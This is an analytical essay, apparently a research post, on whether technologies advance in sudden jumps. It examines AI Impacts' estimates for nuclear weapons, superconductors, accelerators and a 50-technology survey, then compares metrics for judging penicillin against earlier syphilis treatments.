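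Finally, AI Impacts mostly studied cases that someone already suspected of being abrupt. Grace suggested that outsiders may be better at recognising real jumps in some kinds of trend than in others. If so, product trends could have more jumps in this collection even if they don't jump more often in general. She also noted that product features are fairly easy to measure, so researchers are more likely to study them and to find any jumps.

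The counts therefore give little reason to think that scientific metrics are smoother. The individual cases are more informative, since two of the ten large and robust jumps came with new physics.

### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

The usual metric for nuclear weapons is relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as a unit mass of the explosive. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, scores about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before the atomic bomb, scores about 1.85. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scores about 4,500.

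AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes exponential progress. The logarithm of the score rose by about 1.31 in the 1,142 years between gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene, or 0.00115 a year. It then rose by about 7.8 with Fat Man, which equals some 6,800 years of progress at that rate. The researchers rounded this to 7,000. A straight line, or an exponential that ignores gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. The estimate is slightly low because the weight of Fat Man includes the whole bomb, while the weights of the older explosives exclude casings.

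AI Impacts attributed the size of the jump to the huge gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions, not to the chain reaction. It suggested that the amount of energy people can store in a given weight of fuel might one day jump for the same reason.

Weight matters because a plane has to carry the bomb, but it is not the only thing a military cares about. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, proposed energy per dollar as a possibly better measure if the aim is cheap explosions. AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, are:

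| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

The last figure divides the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, by the nine bombs built by the end of 1946. The comparison is rough, partly because the cost of making one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the Nagasaki pilot told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for ammonium nitrate and TNT also cover only the explosive material, so a finished conventional bomb would have cost more.

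AI Impacts could not tell whether nuclear weapons had improved explosive power per dollar. It had no earlier price series, so it could not have measured a jump even if there had been one. The weapons became cheap later. A US plan from around 2013 for 3,000 weapons works out to about $400 per ton, although some of those weapons may have been refurbished.

Another metric is the cost of each death the weapons caused. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that firebombing cost about £5,000 per death, and assumes that each nuclear weapon killed about 100,000 people. On those figures, the wartime bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including the whole Manhattan Project. By 1950, when the US had more than 100 weapons, they cost about a tenth as much per death. A tenfold gain in five years might well be a jump, but to judge that we would need to know the earlier trend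 in the cost of bombing.

AI Impacts noted that some plausible theories of continuous progress predict smooth gains in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than smooth gains in power per weight. The bomb's jump in power per weight is therefore weak evidence against those theories, and there is too little cost data to test them.

### The superconducting temperature record

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury cooled to about 4 kelvin (K) above absolute zero. By 1973 the record temperature for superconductivity had risen to about 23 K. A leading theory from 1957 seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1986 physicists found superconductivity at 35 K in a ceramic from a family of copper-containing materials called cuprates.

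AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists four jumps of at least ten years:

| Year | Material | Temperature | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | 14 |
| 1986 | LaBaCuO4, the first cuprate | 35 K | 26 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a cuprate | 93 K | 140 |
| 1987 | BiCaSrCu2O9, a cuprate | 105 K | 10 |

From 1911 to 1986, the record critical temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.41 K a year. In 1987, YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record by 58 K, or about 141 years of progress at that rate. Because that gain took one year, it came about 140 years ahead of the trend.

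The 1986 discovery was the more theoretically surprising one and won a Nobel Prize, but it produced a much smaller jump on this metric. Grace did not consider that jump robust, because the record had risen unevenly before it. She guessed that there were many unremarkable cuprates, and that people remember a material as the first only if nobody had already found a more exciting one.

The pace of discovery also changed. After YBa2Cu3O7, the record rose by an average of 5.7 K a year. At that rate, the 12 K gain from BiCaSrCu2O9 is only about two years of progress, so whether it counts as a jump depends on which rate the researcher uses.

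The temperature record still measures only one feature of a superconductor. Cuprates are brittle and hard to make into wire, and most hospital MRI scanners still use metal alloys cooled with liquid helium. A metric based on the cost of superconducting magnets would probably have shown no jump in 1987. For both nuclear weapons and cuprates, the jump is clearest in a physical quantity and hard to find in costs.

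### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators push particles such as protons to high speeds and make them collide. AI Impacts tracked three measures of their performance. Particle energy is the energy of each accelerated particle. Centre-of-mass energy is the energy available in a collision to create new particles. The Lorentz factor is a particle's total energy divided by the energy it has at rest, and it rises steeply as the particle approaches the speed of light.

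None of the three had a jump of ten years or more. This is a little surprising for centre-of-mass energy, because physicists switched from firing beams at stationary targets to colliding two beams head-on, which makes far more of the energy available to create particles.

New methods don't necessarily cause jumps. Physicists have switched accelerator designs several times, and energies still rose smoothly. Grace also estimated, from a quick look at a list, that the 20th century saw about 70 advances in basic science on the scale of nuclear fission or the cuprates. She thought that many fewer had immediately given people a new ability. There may have been two jumps only because there were so many advances.

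### Whether sustained effort prevents jumps

One proposed explanation, from Rohin Shah, is that sustained effort uses up the easy gains. This would also explain why features jump more than performance proxies. Builders rarely pursue a feature such as height for its own sake, so a large gain can remain available for years until someone has a reason to pursue it. Grace lists this as an open question and does not test it.

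The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece from the First World War, fits the explanation well. In 1918 it fired shells 42 kilometres high, 227 years ahead of the altitude trend. The gun was inaccurate and carried only a small payload, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time but not worth building, in which case altitude jumped because there had been little demand for it before.

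Superconductors are a harder case, because the record temperature jumped even though physicists had been trying to raise it for 75 years. But most of that work was on metal alloys, and the two physicists who found the first cuprate superconductor had turned to oxides only in 1983. Effort may use up the gains from a known approach while leaving other approaches almost untouched. If so, a long history of effort is a reason to expect smooth progress only until someone finds a new approach.

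Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the US tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it was feasible. This suggests that the bomb was already worth building when physicists discovered it was possible, so there had been no time for years of steady work on fission bombs. But people had been improving explosives for centuries. The bomb supports the effort explanation if the relevant effort is work on fission, and counts against it if the relevant effort is work on explosives.

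A different explanation is that many product metrics have an entry condition. A plane cannot set a record for crossing the Atlantic until it has enough range to cross. Grace estimated that the Wright brothers' first plane, with a top speed of about 30 mph, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have flown that far. Planes then improved for 16 years without affecting the record, until a crossing in 1919 added all of that progress to it at once.

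The same thing happened with the first intercontinental missile in 1957, which was about 500 years ahead of the trend in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to get across. Any missile that could make the crossing would therefore break the record by a wide margin. Grace thought someone watching rocket speeds could have forecast the jump.

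Product metrics often have entry conditions because a product has to work before anyone can use it, while physical quantities such as particle energy usually have none. If this is the main reason product metrics jump, they would jump no matter how hard people had been working on the products.

Separating these explanations would require a dated estimate of how much effort went into improving each metric before any jump. Research spending or the number of researchers might serve. Two details would matter:

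- The estimate should count work on improving a method and leave out ordinary use of it. Shah pointed out that, when the printing press arrived, Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with some 25,000 person-years of labour. He presumed that far less labour went into finding better ways to produce them.
- The estimate should be yearly, because a sudden rise in effort can cause a jump. Grace put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and presumed that this was a sharp increase on earlier spending on explosives research.

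Researchers could compare two metrics for the same technology, one that its makers try to improve directly and one that they mostly ignore. For ships, these might be the cost of carrying a ton of cargo and the size of the largest ship. This would avoid comparing fields as different as bridges and particle physics. The trends would also have to come from a list compiled without jumps in mind.

### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

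Nuño Sempere's survey started from such a list, Wikipedia's history of technology, and he judged that 12 of its 50 technologies had a big discontinuity. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, recorded a reason for each judgment and whether the jump came at the beginning of the technology:

| Technology | Where he saw the jump | At the beginning? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Wright brothers | No |
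| Nuclear weapons | The first atomic bomb, then the hydrogen bomb | Yes |
| Petroleum | Rapid growth from about 1850 | No |
| Printing | Gutenberg's press | No |
| Spaceflight | The start of the space race | Yes |
| Rockets | Spinning rockets, better nozzles and perhaps the V-2 | No |
| Aluminium | Much cheaper production | No |
| Radar | Very fast development in wartime | No |
| Radio | Marconi's work, then cheaper sets using transistors | No |
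| Cars | Ford's speed of production | No |
| Transistors | The MOSFET, the type behind integrated circuits (a "maybe") | No |
| PCR | The invention itself | Yes |

Only three of the 12 big jumps came at the beginning of a technology, which suggests that most happen in fields with a history. However, he dated aviation from long before the Wright brothers, and dating it from the first aeroplane would raise the count to four.

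He did not fix a metric in advance, but judged the jump by price for aluminium, by speed of production for cars and by total use for petroleum. He wanted his estimate to cover all jumps, not only those with good numerical data. This means that nobody can recalculate the results, and a different metric can reverse a judgment. Shah noted that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. Another reader pointed out that the growth in computing power per dollar had hardly changed around 1959, when the MOSFET was invented.

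We also cannot tell from the survey whether scientific metrics are smoother than product metrics, because nearly all of its entries are things people make and use, and it does not sort them by kind of metric.

Shah mostly replied by applying the effort explanation to each case. He thought the jump in the speed of car production was unsurprising, because cars had only just become commercially viable and few people had been trying to make them faster. He thought radar was compatible with smooth progress, because more effort had produced more progress. He accepted that aluminium was probably a relevant jump and that rockets sounded like one.

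To test the objection that broad fields are more likely to contain a jump, Sempere split his list into 21 broad fields and 29 narrow ones. Big jumps were equally common in both (24%). Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad fields (29% against 10%), so the objection may hold for jumps of that size.

Another reader doubted that the exercise was useful, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough variables, a researcher can make almost any development look continuous. The reader thought it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups of people. For example, European ships may have improved gradually, but the Aztecs would have experienced them as a sudden change.

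Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth metrics. Radar improved over several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump because progress was so fast. Radar also affected other people's decisions, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had deployed it. He added that if he had been too ready to see continuity, his figure of 24% would be a lower bound, because he would have put some big jumps in the smaller categories.

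## Judging a drug by its cure rate or by deaths

Sempere judged each technology by whatever measure seemed natural for it, and a different measure sometimes reversed the judgment. Drugs are useful for studying this problem because doctors often recorded several measures of the same treatment. Before penicillin, for example, doctors treated early syphilis with about a year of arsenic and bismuth injections, and most patients quit before the end. Penicillin was no better than a full course of injections. It may have cured about three times as many of the patients who started treatment, yet it caused no sudden fall in deaths.

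### Three measures of a treatment

A researcher can measure a drug's success by:

- the cure rate among finishers, which is the share of patients cured out of those who completed the course
- the cure rate among starters, which is the share cured out of everyone who began it
- the death rate, which is the number of people per 100,000 in the whole population who die of the disease each year

The completion rate, meaning the share of patients who finish the course, connects the two cure rates:

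cure rate among starters = completion rate × cure rate among finishers + (1 − completion rate) × cure rate among those who stop early

Two drugs can therefore have the same cure rate among patients who finish treatment and very different cure rates among all who start it. Statisticians who run clinical trials usually prefer to count everyone who started, because those who finish are not a random sample. Patients who react badly to a harsh drug tend to drop out, and those who remain may be the ones it suits best.

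The death rate depends on the cure rate among people who start treatment, but also on how many people catch the disease, how many of them see a doctor, whether the doctor has the drug, and how long the disease takes to kill.

### What counted as a cure

Syphilis begins with a sore (the primary stage), usually followed by a rash (the secondary stage). It can then stay latent for years, causing no symptoms, before it damages the heart, brain or nerves. Doctors relied on blood tests to detect the disease in this latent stage, and described patients who tested negative as seronegative.

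A negative blood test did not prove that syphilis was cured. According to TIME, when arsenic drugs were new, a few treatments often healed the sore and turned the test negative for a while, but some patients developed late syphilis about ten years later. John Stokes, an American syphilis specialist, and two colleagues proposed a much stricter standard in a 1943 article, reprinted in the Office of War Information's *Syphilis* (1945). They called for two to four years of observation to rule out a relapse, up to ten years to rule out later damage, and between a decade and a lifetime to judge a cure.

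Nobody could apply that standard to a new drug. In 1943 a team led by John Mahoney gave penicillin to four seamen, the first people to receive it for syphilis. The team waited six years before pronouncing them cured, and TIME reported that doctors preferred to wait ten. The early figures for penicillin instead give the share of patients with a negative blood test about a year after treatment.

The cure rate also depends on how early patients start treatment. A League of Nations study found that the chance of a cure was a third higher for patients who began treatment in the earliest stage, before their blood test had turned positive. A campaign that persuaded people to see a doctor sooner would therefore raise the cure rate without any improvement in the drugs.

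### Cure among patients who finished

According to *Treatment of Early Venereal Syphilis with Antibiotics* (Willcox, 1962), doctors reported cure rates above 90% in large groups of patients who completed the arsenic and bismuth course. Early penicillin results were worse. Before May 1944, 85% of patients were seronegative after 11 months, but the figure later fell to 60%.

AI Impacts seems to have misread this passage. Its main text dates the 85% result to 1944, after penicillin had become the main treatment for syphilis, and the 60% appears only in a note. By Willcox's date, the better result comes from a period when penicillin was still scarce, and the worse one from when doctors were using it more widely. This correction strengthens AI Impacts' conclusion that penicillin probably did not bring a leap in effectiveness for patients who completed their treatment.

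Other reports from the time show mixed results. TIME's *Medicine, May 6, 1946* (1946) reported that researchers who had checked hundreds of recent syphilis cases found that penicillin was apparently becoming less effective. TIME also covered a review by Margaret Merrell of Johns Hopkins University, who collected the records of 15,000 patients treated over two years. She found that 25% to 30% still had positive blood tests 20 months after penicillin.

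The U.S. Public Health Service's *VD Fact Sheet* of April 1948 compares several penicillin schedules for secondary syphilis. Roughly six in ten patients were seronegative 12 to 15 months later. Between about one in eight and one in four, depending on the schedule, had already needed more treatment. Larger doses later worked better, and Willcox reports success rates of 80% to 85% for eight daily injections.

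On this metric, the formula for the size of a discontinuity gives a negative number. If the cure rate had been rising before penicillin, a move from 90% to 85% or 60% would put the new drug behind the trend. Penicillin was not necessarily a worse drug, because the 90% and 60% figures may come from different tests of cure and from patients at different stages of the disease. AI Impacts gave the same caution about its own comparison. Still, the figures rule out the large jump in cure rate that penicillin's reputation might suggest.

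### Cure among everyone who started

The two treatments differed much more in how many patients finished them. Willcox cites a 1948 study in which perhaps only a quarter of patients received the minimum curative dose of arsenic and bismuth. According to the U.S. Public Health Service, only 30% of patients with early syphilis who entered clinics for routine treatment received the minimum course of 20 arsenic injections along with a heavy metal. In hospitals, 99% of patients completed their penicillin, which took between 4 and 14 days.

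If a quarter of patients finished the older course, the drugs cured 90% of them, and nobody who stopped early recovered, then the cure rate among those who started was 0.25 × 0.90, or about 23%. Nearly all penicillin patients received a full dose, so their cure rate was close to the 60% to 85% who became seronegative. On these figures, penicillin's cure rate was 2.7 to 3.8 times as high, or 2.2 to 3.1 times as high if 30% of patients finished the older course. AI Impacts' estimate of about four times is a little high for cures because it compares only completion rates and ignores penicillin's lower success rate in the early years.

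The assumption that nobody who stopped early recovered is doubtful. Stokes and colleagues estimated that syphilis "cures" itself in 40% of cases (the quotation marks are theirs), and that a little early treatment adds another 20 to 30 percentage points. They also reported that prolonged treatment was twice as effective as a little treatment given continuously, and five times as effective as treatment given intermittently. These figures give very different answers for the patients who left:

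| Assumed cure rate among those who stopped early | Cure rate among all starters, arsenic and bismuth | Penicillin's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 2.7 to 3.8 times |
| 18% (a fifth of the finishers' rate) | 36% | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| 45% (half of the finishers' rate) | 56% | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| 65% (recovery without treatment, plus a little treatment) | 71% | 0.8 to 1.2 times |

The bottom row probably understates penicillin's benefit. Its 65% refers to lasting freedom from serious disease, while penicillin's 60% to 85% refers to blood tests after about a year, and some patients who still tested positive may have escaped serious disease. Even so, a threefold or fourfold advantage depends mostly on counting as failures all the patients who left.

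These figures may also explain why three-quarters of patients abandoned treatment for a disease that can kill, which puzzled Grace enough that she thought she might be wrong about something. A few injections often healed the sore, and many people escaped serious illness with little treatment. A patient who felt well after a month had to weigh a risk many years away against a year of painful injections. Willcox adds that the drugs' reputation for serious side effects encouraged other patients to stop.

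The comparison also mixes two settings, since most of the patients who abandoned arsenic attended weekly clinics, while those who completed penicillin were in hospital. By 1943 doctors had developed much shorter arsenic courses, including a five-day drip, which a hospital patient would almost certainly finish. Stokes and colleagues thought these courses cured about as many patients as the long ones, though they estimated that the five-day drip killed between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300 patients. Compared with that drip, penicillin would lose most of its advantage in completion, but its advantage in safety would be far larger.

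We cannot convert the gain into years of progress, whichever row of the table is closest to the truth, because Grace could not find the earlier trend.

### Reported cases

If penicillin cured many more of the people who started treatment, fewer people should have passed syphilis on. According to AI Impacts, reported cases in the United States fell by about 80% over fifteen years. The largest change in a single year, in 1944, equaled only four years of earlier progress, though the data series starts only in 1941.

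The U.S. Public Health Service's *VD Fact Sheet* (1953) has a longer series, starting in 1919, but it does not provide a better trend. Reported cases rose from about 100,000 in 1919 to 486,000 in 1941, partly because more states reported and doctors looked harder for cases. The count jumped by 43% between 1937 and 1938, around the time Thomas Parran, the US Surgeon General, launched a national campaign of blood testing and treatment. The Public Health Service warns that changes in the effort to find cases affect the figures as much as changes in the disease do.

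The fall in 1944 has the same problem. Cases rose by 20% in 1943 and then fell by 19% in 1944, from 576,000 to 468,000. These are fiscal years, so the 1944 count ends in June 1944, when few civilians could get penicillin. Part of the 1943 peak may have come from wartime testing, which found syphilis in about 4.6% of the first two million men called up for military service. It is also unclear what rate of progress AI Impacts used to get four years, because the count was higher in 1943 than in 1941.

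The total also combines new infections with old ones that doctors have only just found. Separating the stages gives a very different picture of the years after the war:

| Civilian cases reported | 1947 | 1953 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and secondary (recent infections) | 106,539 | 9,551 | −91% |
| Early latent | 107,767 | 32,287 | −70% |
| Late and late latent | 121,980 | 100,195 | −18% |
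| All cases, including those present from birth | 372,963 | 156,099 | −58% |

Recent infections almost disappeared in six years, while the count of late cases barely changed. The drop in recent infections was probably real and not a result of doctors looking less hard, because health workers found that 54% of the sexual contacts they examined in 1946 were infected, compared with only 33% in 1952.

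Even the primary and secondary cases show no jump of ten years. They rose between 1944 and 1947, so there was no earlier progress to extrapolate. After that they fell so fast that no further drop was far ahead of the new trend. The largest, a 43% fall in 1951, was only about five months ahead of the trend since 1947. Two things probably slowed the effect. Treating an infected person prevents the cases they would have caused, and the further cases those would have led to, so the benefit builds up over several years. Penicillin also took time to reach people outside hospitals. Willcox dates practical outpatient treatment to 1945, when doctors began injecting the drug in a mixture of oil and beeswax that kept it in the body for longer.

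### Deaths from syphilis

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. The largest deviation was a drop worth about five years of progress around 1940, too early for penicillin to have caused it.

The Public Health Service's figures allow a closer look at the years on either side of 1943, when doctors first used penicillin for syphilis:

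| Measure | 1939 | 1943 | 1950 | Yearly fall, 1939–43 | Yearly fall, 1943–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis deaths per 100,000 people | 11.1 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5% | 8% |
| Infant deaths from syphilis per 1,000 births | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 19% | 18% |
| First admissions to mental hospitals for syphilis, per 100,000 people | 6.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 3% | 11% |

Deaths fell faster after 1943, but the change was gradual. If the pace of 1939 to 1943 had continued, the rate in 1952 would have been 5.6 deaths per 100,000 instead of 3.7. The 1952 rate was about eight years ahead of the earlier trend, but that lead built up over nine years.

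Infants who caught syphilis from their mothers died in their first year, so a better drug should have reduced their deaths almost at once. According to the 1948 fact sheet, penicillin given to pregnant women as late as the last three months protected the child better than a course of at least ten arsenic and ten heavy-metal injections begun before the fifth month. Yet infant deaths fell at almost the same pace before and after penicillin. The largest drop of the period, from 0.25 to 0.16 in 1946, was only about two years ahead of the trend.

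Penicillin may have reduced deaths even though the trend did not change. Infant deaths were already falling by almost a fifth every year, perhaps because doctors were testing more pregnant women and treating them with arsenic. That method might have run out of easy gains, in which case penicillin kept the trend going. A metric that improves steadily through a series of separate advances will show no jump for any of them, even if each one was necessary.

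The choice of starting year also matters for deaths. The 1948 fact sheet has a longer series, which uses an older way of classifying deaths. In that series the death rate barely changed between 1933 (15.1) and 1939 (15.0), then dropped to 14.4 in 1940. A researcher who based the trend only on 1933 to 1939 would conclude that this 4% drop came about 36 years early. AI Impacts began its series in 1916 and got a much smaller figure for about the same date.

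A change in the rules for recording deaths can produce a false jump. A 1949 revision of the international list of causes of death cut the number of deaths attributed to syphilis by about 26%. At the pace of decline from 1939 to 1948, that alone would look like four years of progress. In its 1953 fact sheet, the Public Health Service adjusted its earlier figures to remove the effect.

### Why syphilis deaths respond slowly

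Most adults who die of syphilis caught it many years earlier. Suppose these deaths occur evenly between 10 and 30 years after infection, and a new drug cures every new infection but none of the old ones. Deaths would stay level for ten years and then fall by 5% of their original number each year for twenty years. The cure rate for new infections would jump immediately, but the death rate would decline steadily, starting a decade later.

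Penicillin also cured many people who already had latent syphilis, so deaths could fall sooner than in this example. But no drug can repair an artery or nerve that the disease has already destroyed, so some patients died of old damage after penicillin had killed the bacteria.

The delay may also explain why deaths were falling before penicillin, which AI Impacts found strange. Many of the people who would have died around 1940 had caught syphilis in the 1910s and 1920s, when Salvarsan and later arsenic drugs were replacing mercury, so some of the decline could be a late effect of those drugs. AI Impacts suggested Parran's 1938 campaign as another cause. The campaign could have helped quickly by finding and treating people with latent infections, but preventing new infections could hardly have prevented many adult deaths within two years. A third suggestion is that syphilis bacteria became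 less dangerous over the 19th and 20th centuries, but AI Impacts knew of no reason for that change to have happened in the 1940s in particular.

The available data cannot separate these causes, but they show that the year the trend in the death rate changes is a poor indicator of when treatment improved.

### Sulfa drugs and acute infections

A new drug's effect can show up in deaths when the disease kills quickly. Sulfa drugs, the family that began with Prontosil, came into wide use in the United States in 1937 and were the first effective treatment for several infections. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) estimates how much these drugs reduced American deaths between 1937 and 1943.

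The economists used a time-series analysis, which looks for a change in the trend of one disease's death rate after the drugs arrive, and a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares diseases the drugs could treat with diseases they could not. For example, sulfa drugs did little for tuberculosis, so its death rate can indicate what might have happened to other infections without the drugs. If deaths from a treatable disease fell by 40% and deaths from comparable untreatable diseases fell by 15%, the estimated effect of the drugs would be 25 percentage points. This comparison helps remove the effects of better food, housing and hospitals, provided that those changes affected both groups about equally.

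Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that sulfa drugs reduced:

- deaths of mothers in pregnancy and childbirth by 24% to 36%
- deaths from pneumonia by 17% to 32%
- deaths from scarlet fever by 52% to 65%

Deaths from pneumonia, scarlet fever and infections after childbirth usually occur within days or weeks of falling ill, so an effective drug soon lowers the annual death count. Syphilis takes much longer to kill adults, so a six-year comparison would miss most of the adult deaths that a better treatment prevented.

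These estimates measure how far deaths fell below the level expected without the drugs, not how many years early the progress came. To convert them we need to know how fast deaths would have fallen otherwise. The table applies the exponential formula to two assumed rates:

| Cause of death | Years ahead if deaths had been falling by 5% a year | Years ahead if deaths had been falling by 2% a year |
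|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 5 to 9 | 14 to 22 |
| Pneumonia | 4 to 8 | 9 to 19 |
| Scarlet fever | 15 to 21 | 37 to 52 |

Only scarlet fever passes AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off at both rates. The figures also cover six years of progress, so the jump in any single year would be smaller. A drug can therefore have a clear, large effect on deaths without counting as a discontinuity if deaths were already falling fast.

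A drug's effect is much harder to see in deaths from all causes. Jayachandran and colleagues found that sulfa drugs cut total mortality by 2% to 3% and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. That is a lot for one family of drugs, but a bad influenza season could easily mask it in a single year's figures. The effect of curing syphilis would be even harder to see. Grace concluded that curing every case in one year would not have visibly changed life expectancy. Jayachandran and colleagues also found that white Americans benefited more than black Americans from sulfa drugs, so a national death rate reflects who received the drugs as well as how well they worked.

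### Matching the measure to the drug

The cure rate among patients who finish treatment is the right measure for comparing what two drugs do once they are in the body. It would have shown a large gain for the first drug to cure a previously incurable infection. It misses any improvement that makes a treatment easier to complete, which was probably most of what penicillin offered syphilis patients. A researcher should also check the starting cure rate, because a rate already above 90% leaves little room for a gain on an ordinary percentage scale.

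The cure rate among patients who start treatment includes both kinds of improvement, but it is easy to get wrong. Researchers have to find out what happened to the patients who left, and use the same test of cure after the same number of months for both drugs. They should also compare the new drug with the best older treatment available in a similar setting, not just the most common one. When records of patients who left early are missing, a range like the one for arsenic and bismuth is more informative than a single ratio.

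Death counts are the best metric for a common disease that kills within weeks, once the drug has reached most of the people who need it. For a slow disease, it is better to count an event that happens soon after infection, such as a new primary case or the death of an infant. Researchers can still use deaths from a slow disease, but they should decide in advance how long to wait and expect the death curve to bend rather than drop suddenly. An earlier drug may also cause such a bend.

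## Judging a drug by its cost or by the speed of treatment

Cure rates and death rates leave out what patients go through to get well. The inclusive cost of a treatment counts everything that patients, or whoever pays for them, give up for it:

- the price of the drug, and of the doctors and hospital beds that go with it
- the patient's time
- pain, for example from repeated injections
- side effects
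- the risk that the treatment itself will kill the patient

A drug can have a much lower inclusive cost than another without curing more of the patients who finish treatment. AI Impacts thought that if penicillin made an abrupt difference to syphilis treatment, the difference was probably in inclusive cost.

### From mercury to penicillin

Doctors had been treating syphilis with mercury for over 400 years when Salvarsan appeared. Ayres wrote in *The Treatment of Syphilis* (1902) that there was no hope of eradicating the disease unless the patient took a full dose constantly for about three years. According to *Some Points on the Modern Treatment of Syphilis* (1909), the usual prescription was a daily pill for two years. The pills caused colic, diarrhoea and an inflamed mouth. Many patients stopped taking them and, when no symptoms followed, never resumed treatment. Mercury could also destroy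 nerves, kidneys and teeth, and many patients died of mercury poisoning.

According to Parascandola's *John Mahoney and the Introduction of Penicillin to Treat Syphilis*, the arsenic and bismuth injections that replaced mercury required weekly visits to a doctor for a year or more. American clinics that pooled their results recommended an even longer schedule of 20 to 30 arsenic injections without a break, then a heavy metal for a year after all signs of the disease had gone (*Cooperative Clinical Studies of the Treatment of Syphilis in the United States*). *Drugs That Changed Society* reports that the process for making Salvarsan sometimes left poisonous contaminants in it.

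The rapid arsenic courses of the early 1940s took between five days and several weeks, but they needed close supervision and carried a higher risk of bad reactions.

Mahoney's first four penicillin patients received six injections a day for eight days, and his team saw no significant toxic effects. Eight days is about 1/46 of a year. TIME's *Quick VD Cure* describes a later trial in which a single injection made syphilis noninfectious within 72 hours, at a time when some schedules required 100 injections over eight days. Doctors now treat early syphilis with one injection, as *Is it Time to Test and Treat for Syphilis?* explains.

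### The verdict on inclusive cost

AI Impacts tentatively guessed that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in inclusive cost, based on how much Salvarsan had improved on mercury. The group had no series of costs from which to calculate a past rate of progress. The guess does not rule out a moderate discontinuity.

In 2015 Grace guessed that penicillin was worth a few decades of earlier progress in cost, and probably not much more. Whether that is a jump depends on when the previous improvement came, because the formula subtracts the years since then. If penicillin was worth thirty years of progress and cost had not improved since Salvarsan in 1910, it would be almost exactly on trend. If a safer arsenic drug had set the previous record in the 1930s, most of the thirty years would remain after the subtraction.

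The argument from Salvarsan also fits badly with AI Impacts' rule for trends, which keeps the old rate after a single jump. If Salvarsan was one jump after four centuries of slow progress with mercury, under the rule penicillin is compared with the slow rate and counts as a second large jump, like the pyramid at Meidum, though probably not a robust one. The guess agrees with the rule only if there were at least two jumps before penicillin, such as Salvarsan and one of its successors.

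Some of the evidence for how much Salvarsan improved treatment is also weak. AI Impacts says the drug won Paul Ehrlich a Nobel Prize, but he received his prize in 1908, two years before Salvarsan came into use. The doctor AI Impacts quotes praising Salvarsan expected mercury to remain valuable, and doctors did go on combining mercury with arsenic drugs. Salvarsan was a great improvement, but nobody has shown that it was as great an improvement as penicillin.

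### Whether treatment time alone shows a jump

Length of treatment is the easiest part of inclusive cost to quantify. The exponential formula also works for a quantity that people want to reduce, if you divide the old value by the new one.

Suppose the usual course lasted two years in 1909 and one year in 1942. The logarithm of its length then fell by 0.021 a year. The step from 365 days to 8 days is a fall of 3.82, which equals about 182 years of progress at that rate, and one year had passed. Other readings of the historical sources give very different results:

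| Assumed length of treatment before penicillin | Penicillin's eight days in 1943 |
|---|---|
| Three years in 1902, one year in 1942 | 138 years early |
| Two years in 1909, one year in 1942 | 181 years early |
| Two years in 1909, eighteen months in 1942 | 484 years early |
| Two years in 1909, one year in 1910 | 27 years late |

The last row assumes that Salvarsan halved the length of treatment in a single year, and extrapolates that rate. This is the closest numerical version of the argument that penicillin was not a jump because recent progress had also been very fast. But if the length had halved every year from 1910, treatment would have taken a few thousandths of a second by 1943, so nobody would accept this as a trend. Penicillin was a large jump in speed relative to any reasonable trend through the usual courses of treatment.

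However, AI Impacts normally tracks the best result that anyone had achieved, and the fastest arsenic treatment, a five-day drip, was slightly faster than penicillin. The large jump in speed would then belong to the drip, which came more than 150 years early on the first two sets of assumptions. Doctors did not adopt it for everyone because it killed some patients. Speed alone is therefore a misleading metric here, since a researcher using it could credit the biggest advance to a treatment that most patients were right to avoid.

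The number of days from first to last injection also differs from the time a patient gives up. Someone on the weekly schedule made about 52 visits in a year and could work in between. An early penicillin patient spent eight days, or 192 hours, in hospital. The two treatments would have taken equal time if each weekly visit, including the journey, took 3.7 hours. Early penicillin patients also still needed 48 injections. Penicillin probably saved patients much more time once doctors could give it in eight daily injections outside hospital.

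According to the Army Service Forces' *Monthly Progress Report* (1945), US soldiers lost an average of 42 days of service per case of syphilis or gonorrhoea in 1939 and 6.5 days in 1944. These figures combine two diseases, and doctors had begun treating gonorrhoea with sulfa drugs in the 1930s, so we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to penicillin. With only two dates, we also cannot see the trend before penicillin.

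### The price of penicillin

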